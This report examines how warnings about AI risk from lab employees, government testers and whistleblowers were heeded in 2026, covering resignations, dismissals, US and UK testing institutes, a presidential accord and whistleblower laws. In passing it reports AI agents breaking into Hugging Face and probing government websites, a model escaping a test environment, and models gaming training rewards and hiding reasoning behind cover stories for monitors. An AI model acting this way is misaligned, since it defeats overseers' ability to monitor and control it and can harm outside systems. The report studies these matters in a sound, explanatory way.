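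Coxon's main factual claim was about what his colleagues believed. He offered no document or test result, but several colleagues confirmed the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger also said the company had no plan clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both posts appear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

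These replies made the resignation much harder to dismiss as one person's opinion, but they confirmed only that the fear was sincere and common. Hubinger added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present systems had little chance of gaining such power. Sources also disagree about his figure. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), a CNN report, gives it as under 10%, but the post that Nolan quotes puts it above 10%.

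It is hard to judge how much Coxon gave up by leaving. Paddo writes that he left before his first shares vested, while Anthropic was reportedly preparing a stock-market listing that could value it near $2 trillion. But he had been there only a few months, and a newspaper had an interview ready 18 minutes before his first post. People who leave with a message often arrange publicity, so the interview's timing is weak evidence about whether he was right.

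Anthropic told CNN that it builds models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace releases together. Five days after the resignation, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the two differed on the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

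Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon failed to say what people should do. Coxon did mention a ban, but not who would enforce it or what would end it. He and Amodei could agree on every fact about the danger and still disagree about a ban. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Coxon might think a ban would halve it to 5%, while Amodei might think less careful rivals would ignore the ban, so that it would do nothing or cause harm.

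### The October departures

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left at the start of October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thought too dangerous for more capable systems. He wanted labs to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

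OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Some of this resembles what Robinson asked for, but none of it addresses his complaint that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next.

In the same week, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it. Korbak said managers told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that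 all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether this was retaliation. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that Wang had asked for her access to the inbox to be removed. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

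Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage warnings. The three former employees wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know which conduct led to the dismissals may decide to avoid outside researchers altogether.

### Fears about models nobody outside can see

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

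The sources gave two technical reasons. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Labs also rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the monitors.

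Outsiders can check part of this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the companies have internal models of extraordinary ability. The claims about control are harder to test because they rest mostly on anonymous descriptions of private experiments. However, Korbak and his colleagues also wrote, under their own names, that labs were losing the ability to monitor their models, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the trend was negative.

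Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, or would choose profit over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said the company had already delayed pretraining one model to improve security.

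### Whether incidents moved companies more than words

The order of events in 2026 gives some help in separating the effect of warnings from the effect of incidents.

| Date | Warning or incident | What companies did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two OpenAI employees email executives about monitoring | OpenAI keeps its tests on schedule |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; lab staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security in August; OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training during investigations |
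| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Amodei calls for a slower pace on 12 September and Altman agrees |
| 25 September | News breaks that OpenAI agents probed US government websites | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, then cancels a release |
| 24 November | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models | Anthropic announces a training delay on 30 November |

OpenAI is the closest case to a controlled comparison. Its staff had complained about security for years before the break-in without getting the change they wanted. In the month after it, the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers, according to one of Reuters' sources. The same leaders faced similar complaints before and after, and the main difference was that everyone could now see an attack had happened.

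The comparison is imperfect because press coverage, competitors' disclosures and the July letter arrived at about the same time. Nolan attributes the training pauses partly to staff concerns. The warnings also depended on the incidents. NPR reported that the break-in contributed to Coxon's resignation, and Amodei opened his September essay with the prospect of self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack.

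Amodei promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman matched the commitment the same day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay without promising the same. At the end of the month, the main American AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the US president.

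These slowdowns were only partial. On 28 August, while the investigations were still under way, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time. Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests. A test result led to that decision, rather than a resignation or a break-in, and tests can prompt action before anyone is hurt or quits.

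Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Publication can't have caused the delay, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, in the Axios report. The private worries that employees described to Axios might have caused it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

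The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, and its rivals can keep training. The estimate comes from a model made by a group that has long wanted stronger action, and it leaves out any benefit from better security, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for waiting.

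### Reasons to discount the warnings

Calling a product dangerously powerful can advertise it, so warnings from AI company staff may be suspected of being marketing. Coxon denied that his warning was "a marketing stunt" and wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". The suspicion is more plausible when a company praises its own unreleased model shortly before selling shares than when concerns about weak monitoring appear in private emails or an employee publicly calls his employer irresponsible.

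Critics also suspect that the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would give their companies control of the industry. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Rich companies can afford assessments more easily than small ones, which supports the critics, but the waiting period would mostly restrain whichever company is ahead. Meta also had its own interest in light regulation when LeCun made his accusation, and its present chief scientist signed the July letter.

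Ideology is a subtler problem, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, and their fear may reflect what they believed before they arrived. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure was higher, at above 10% for a single decade, but not by so much that it obviously reflects secret evidence. A listener learns more from people who have changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, wrote that even after three years of testing AI capabilities he found the recent pace "a shock". His surprise is evidence of fast progress, but it does not by itself show that catastrophe is likely.

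The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made perhaps the best case against relying on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from tested physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so a figure of 10% is a personal judgement expressed as a number, even when it comes from an insider who knows more about one model.

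Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for ordinary safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and limits on system access, to work. The Hugging Face attack is partly evidence against their argument, because it happened during a test, before the agents had spread. But it also supports them, because OpenAI had neglected the kind of safeguards they recommend.

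Their argument about probabilities does not show that the danger is small. Someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% has no better-founded figure to replace it. The argument also does not apply to many staff warnings, since an executive does not need to estimate the chance of human extinction to decide whether to watch agents during a cybersecurity test.

Early alarms may have made later ones easier to dismiss. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, others rightly reject it, and by the time the technology has advanced enough to justify the concern, they have learned to ignore the subject. The effect is plausible, but research on false alarms in other fields points to only a moderate loss of trust, and the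 attention Coxon received suggests that people had not stopped listening.

Finally, most of the people giving these warnings keep building AI. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Supporters included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

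People who keep building AI may still sincerely fear it. Coxon, who had reason to be harsh, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". Marks cited commercial pressure as another reason. But a company that profits from this belief should expect outsiders to ask what evidence would make it stop building.

### Where each warning stopped

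| Warning | What the recipients did | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | OpenAI defended its record | Voiced: signers said they could not give details |
| Emails about monitoring | Put the release schedule first | Ranked |
| Years of complaints about security | Made large changes only after the break-in | Ranked |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Labs endorsed it and slowed some work | Acted upon: no agreed way to pace the whole industry |
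| Coxon's resignation | Amodei mostly agreed; Anthropic kept developing models | Acted upon |
| Robinson's essay | OpenAI promised better safeguards | Ranked, by his account; OpenAI disagrees |
| Fears about unreleased models | Anthropic delayed one model; OpenAI tightened its rules | Disputed: believed or ranked |

The last case is uncertain because the employees made two different accusations. Showing executives the test results might help if they have lost touch with the risks, as some employees said, but not if they understand the risks and prefer the profits.

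Amodei believed much of what Coxon said, and more than 1,300 people signed the July letter, yet development continued. More evidence of danger might not stop it while each lab expects its rivals to continue. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That is why the signers addressed their request to the US government rather than to their employers.

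## Warnings about AI inside government

The government that the signers appealed to already had people testing the labs' models. They work in a small US Commerce Department unit that the Biden administration created in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

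CAISI's staff can't block a release or make a company fix a flaw, so their findings matter only if someone with more power acts on them.

### From a test to a decision

CAISI tests companies' models by agreement. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The testers can report a flaw to the company, which may repair it, and to the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to them.

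On 2 June Trump created a second route by executive order, telling the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The director could therefore receive a serious finding that never reaches the engineers who built the model.

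Under the same order, companies may volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the detailed rules by early August but planned to show them only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Two directors and a publication halt

Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026 and was out of the job by Thursday. The Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out because of his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

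If the sources are right, the White House rejected Burns, an expert, because of a former employer. He had hardly had time to deliver an unwelcome finding, so he was not removed for giving a warning. But many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked at a frontier lab, and they may now expect similar treatment.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and the department gave CyberScoop no further details. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) says Fall resigned, but later cites reports that the White House "ousted" him. The public evidence does not establish that Fall left in protest or was forced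 out. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

The White House also restricted what the testers could tell people. CAISI deleted its announcement of the May agreements a few days after publishing it, at the White House's request. Sources told Gold, for the CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

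Security is a reasonable ground for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. It is a weaker ground for keeping CAISI out of meetings with other agencies, another restriction that CNN's sources described, because the people at those meetings could have acted on a finding.

The halt drew objections from both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Budd wrote to two officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped impose the halt. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that the White House replaced Cairncross in November.

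CAISI did publish some results after June. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and found its cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February. Later in July the agency and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The focus on Chinese models may be innocent, since American companies share unreleased models in confidence. Trump's AI plan also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether those models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions, a question the plan mentioned.

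The Kimi K3 assessment also included American models for comparison. The leading ones achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the Chinese models achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Lutnick presented the assessment as proof that the United States was ahead, but the same figures could have served as a warning about what American models can do.

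### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023, also has no power to block a model. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The figures probably differ because only Transformer counts a temporary loan to CAISI.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About three times as many |
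| Regular funding | $10 million a year | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Publication in July 2026 | Restricted; some reports on Chinese models | Published its own analysis and a joint report |
| Link to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office, by November | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |

AI companies have used AISI's findings. Before releasing a model, a company usually publishes a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI's warnings therefore reached people who could fix the flaws, and the companies acknowledged them in public. CAISI may also have found flaws but reported them privately or under rules that stopped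 the companies from mentioning them.

AISI also gave a strategic warning about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July it compared the best of them with closed models, which their owners control, using narrow tests of individual hacking skills and longer exercises in which a model had to attack a simulated network. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but readers could check his account against AISI's own analysis.

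Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by the 27th, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it the instruction and initial access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The finding matters because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

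The British and American governments had little direct power over a Chinese company's release, so taking the warning more seriously would mainly have meant preparing likely victims. In August, according to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. Khanna cited both the assessment and the escape when asking Lutnick how the department would prevent similar incidents. The assessment had therefore prompted a question from Congress within weeks, which is well short of a precaution.

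AISI's influence on British ministers is harder to trace. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, but does not name a decision that changed because of one of its findings. AISI clearly has better access than CAISI, but it is uncertain whether British officials act on its warnings more often than American officials act on CAISI's.

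### When Washington acted

In April Anthropic said Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, where officials began to consider more oversight. In June Anthropic released Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models because officials feared users could get around the safeguards. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

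Neither restriction lasted long. The department lifted its order at the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not grounded in technical facts. OpenAI complied with the request but called the approach unsustainable.

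CAISI played a small part in this. Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision. It describes a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

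The government had therefore acted on a fear about a particular model without relying much on its own specialists. Outsiders cannot tell whether it heeded a valid warning or reacted to a false alarm, because they do not know what CAISI's tests found or how easily people could defeat the safeguards. The models' return does not settle the question, since Anthropic may have improved the safeguards during those weeks, or the danger may have been small all along.

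The administration may have wanted to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove limits on military use of its models. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the White House also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. It still treated the two companies differently, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

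### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing harm, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). These claims are compatible if Trump believed that people could misuse AI for hacking but AI would not escape human control.

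Like Bessent, Trump argued that limits would help China. He also questioned the people giving the warning, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Under the theory of costly signals, a request that could ruin the person making it is a reason to take that person more seriously. Trump saw it as poor business judgement. Sacks later accused Amodei of regulatory capture. The two men discounted similar warnings for opposite reasons, Trump because regulation would ruin the companies and Sacks because it would help them.

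Politics made the warnings easier to reject. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming election. Trump grouped the alarm with the investigation of his links to Russia and his impeachments. A listener who thinks opponents organised a warning will see each additional expert as part of the campaign rather than as independent evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Trump the week before, so lack of access was not the main obstacle.

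Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an AI safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The best-documented change during that time was a series of incident disclosures, including the news on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

But the shift had begun before that news. Lau and colleagues report that on 19 September Trump had announced he would create an "AI Force" and appoint someone to oversee AI, while promising not to hinder the industry. The midterm elections were also approaching, and the Associated Press described AI as a political liability. So much happened in two weeks that nobody outside the White House can say how much each event contributed.

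There is also little sign that Trump had come to believe the warnings. He could sign the accord without believing them, because it fitted his view that the industry could look after itself. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes all of these commitments as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the accord "morally binding". The accord left room for later legislation. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

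In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the new body, by then called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force is supposed to carry out the accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own safety standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

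Under the accord, an engineer's concern that might previously have stopped with a manager could still reach an outside auditor and then the review committee. But the accord gives the government no legal power to overrule company leaders who put the release schedule first, as OpenAI's executives did when two employees warned them about monitoring. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can stop a release, but it had not published a standard for when it would.

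### How close evaluators should be to power

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP's sources were two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said Trump had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on AI risks.

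Scholars of intelligence have argued about this kind of arrangement since 1949. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later led the CIA's work on national estimates, wrote that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not so close as to lose their own objectivity. He worried about politicisation, in which expert assessments, or the way they are handled, are bent to suit policy. The political scientist Willmoore Kendall replied that Kent kept analysts too far from the choices leaders actually face.

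The distance between experts and decision-makers was a problem at CAISI in the summer of 2026, when its staff had the expertise but other people made the decision about Fable. Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. There is better evidence of political control over how the government handles CAISI's work, including the deleted notice, the publication halt and, if the Post's sources are right, the choice of director. This control can matter as much as rewriting a report, because testers who know that the White House removed a director over a past employer may soften an awkward result before anyone asks them to.

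Britain's experience suggests that an organization can have access to senior officials and still publish its findings. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister, and AISI still publishes. Outsiders can therefore check officials' accounts of published findings against the originals. Openness may also be easier for the British government because most frontier models come from American companies, so a British report about their flaws does not embarrass a British industry.

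A law could give CAISI some protection. A bill that the House science committee considered in June would write the centre's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it. Transformer reports that another draft would authorise $100 million. Some officials would rather send the testing to the NSA, but others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Moving the testing there would bring the testers closer to national security decisions, but would probably make their findings even harder for outsiders to see.

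### What secrecy hides

Because of the publication halt, outsiders can no longer infer much from the absence of a public warning. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and testers who are free to publish would issue a warning about 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If they published no warning, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 5%. If officials had told them not to publish, it would stay at 20%. People who find CAISSI's silence reassuring are assuming that its staff are free to publish warnings, which may not be true.

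Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the testers. Outsiders can't count how many serious flaws they have reported, how many were real, or how often officials acted. Paul Christiano led AI safety work at CAISI, but by August CNN was describing him as a former adviser to the centre, without saying why he had left. He is one of the few insiders to have put a number on the risk, giving a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His work at CAISI gives that estimate some weight, but outsiders can't tell whether it reflects tests he saw there or views he already held.

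The government could disclose more without publishing instructions for an attack. It could report how many models the testers examined, how many serious flaws they found and how many the companies fixed. It could release the technical details once the flaws were no longer dangerous. Congressional committees could examine the classified results sooner and check whether the testers had warned about Fable before the June order, or whether the officials who issued it had acted on something else.

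## Legal protection and reporting channels for AI workers

An AI researcher who tells a regulator or Congress about a dangerous model risks retaliation. More than half of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample faced it. Laws against retaliation make it safer to give a warning, and some also require companies to pass reports up to their directors. These laws do much less to make the recipient believe a warning, rank it above other concerns or act on it.

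### Dangers that break no law

For staff at most American frontier labs, the most important protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from punishing workers who report a violation of a law or regulation to the government or to a superior. The main gap, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the think tank LawAI, is that the section doesn't protect someone who reports a serious public risk when no existing law has been broken.

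Many of the dangers that AI staff fear may not be covered by existing rules. A worker who sees a factory dumping chemicals can usually point to a rule against it, but a researcher who finds that a model hides its abilities may have no such rule to cite.

Federal law leaves a similar gap. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only by government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct.

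Existing law can sometimes cover an employee's warning about AI safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. If a lab had told investors that a model was safe when its own tests suggested otherwise, a researcher might be able to report the statement under the Act. But the warning would go to the SEC, whose staff are trained to judge financial disclosures rather than AI models.

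### Agreements not to criticise

Contracts can widen the gap in legal protection. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the terms would have stopped former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even using facts that were already public. Unlike a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, a non-disparagement clause like this one also covers opinions and common knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares worth nearly $2 million.

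OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It did so under pressure from the press, not because a court or regulator had ordered it to. That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements also seemed to require permission before they could raise concerns with regulators. The company denied ever barring such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

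Other companies still enforce such terms. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical book, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. The book was not mainly a warning about AI, but her case could discourage Meta's AI researchers from speaking out.

### Whom the laws protect

Three measures address these gaps. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in the US Congress.

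| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Proposed |
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, contractors, and relatives who might suffer | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Reporting what | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security lapse |
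| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or superiors | An internal channel or public authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or superiors |
| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Set by national law; the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects warnings about more than illegal conduct, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A danger to 40 people doesn't qualify, and neither does a human-directed cyberattack of any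 size.

It is also unclear which employees can report such a risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of these employees could cover much of a lab's workforce or only a few members of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. All employees can report a breach of the Act itself, because a breach counts as illegal conduct under the older law. Contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, generally have neither protection.

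SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet that threshold in January 2026. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal body, so staff working on military projects may have less protection than their colleagues.

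The Act's rules of evidence are more generous to employees. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. While the case continues, a judge can order the company to stop the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the Act's reporting rules. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the employee's lawsuit is a much greater threat than the fine.

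The European Directive covers more people and sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when someone has good reason to think the danger is imminent. But it protects reports about breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside it. This is less of a problem than it would be in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a careless release might itself be illegal. The link between the two laws took effect in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and the EU's AI Office had opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025.

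The American bill comes closest to protecting workers who warn of dangers that break no law, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also override any contract that waives its protections, including one that forces disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still debating the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, and the protection remained a proposal.

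New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Their best-known provisions require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July. None of these duties in itself stops a company from dismissing an employee who gives a warning. New York's general whistleblower law protects staff more firmly. It includes contractors and applies to reports of significant harm to even one person.

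### What companies promise their staff

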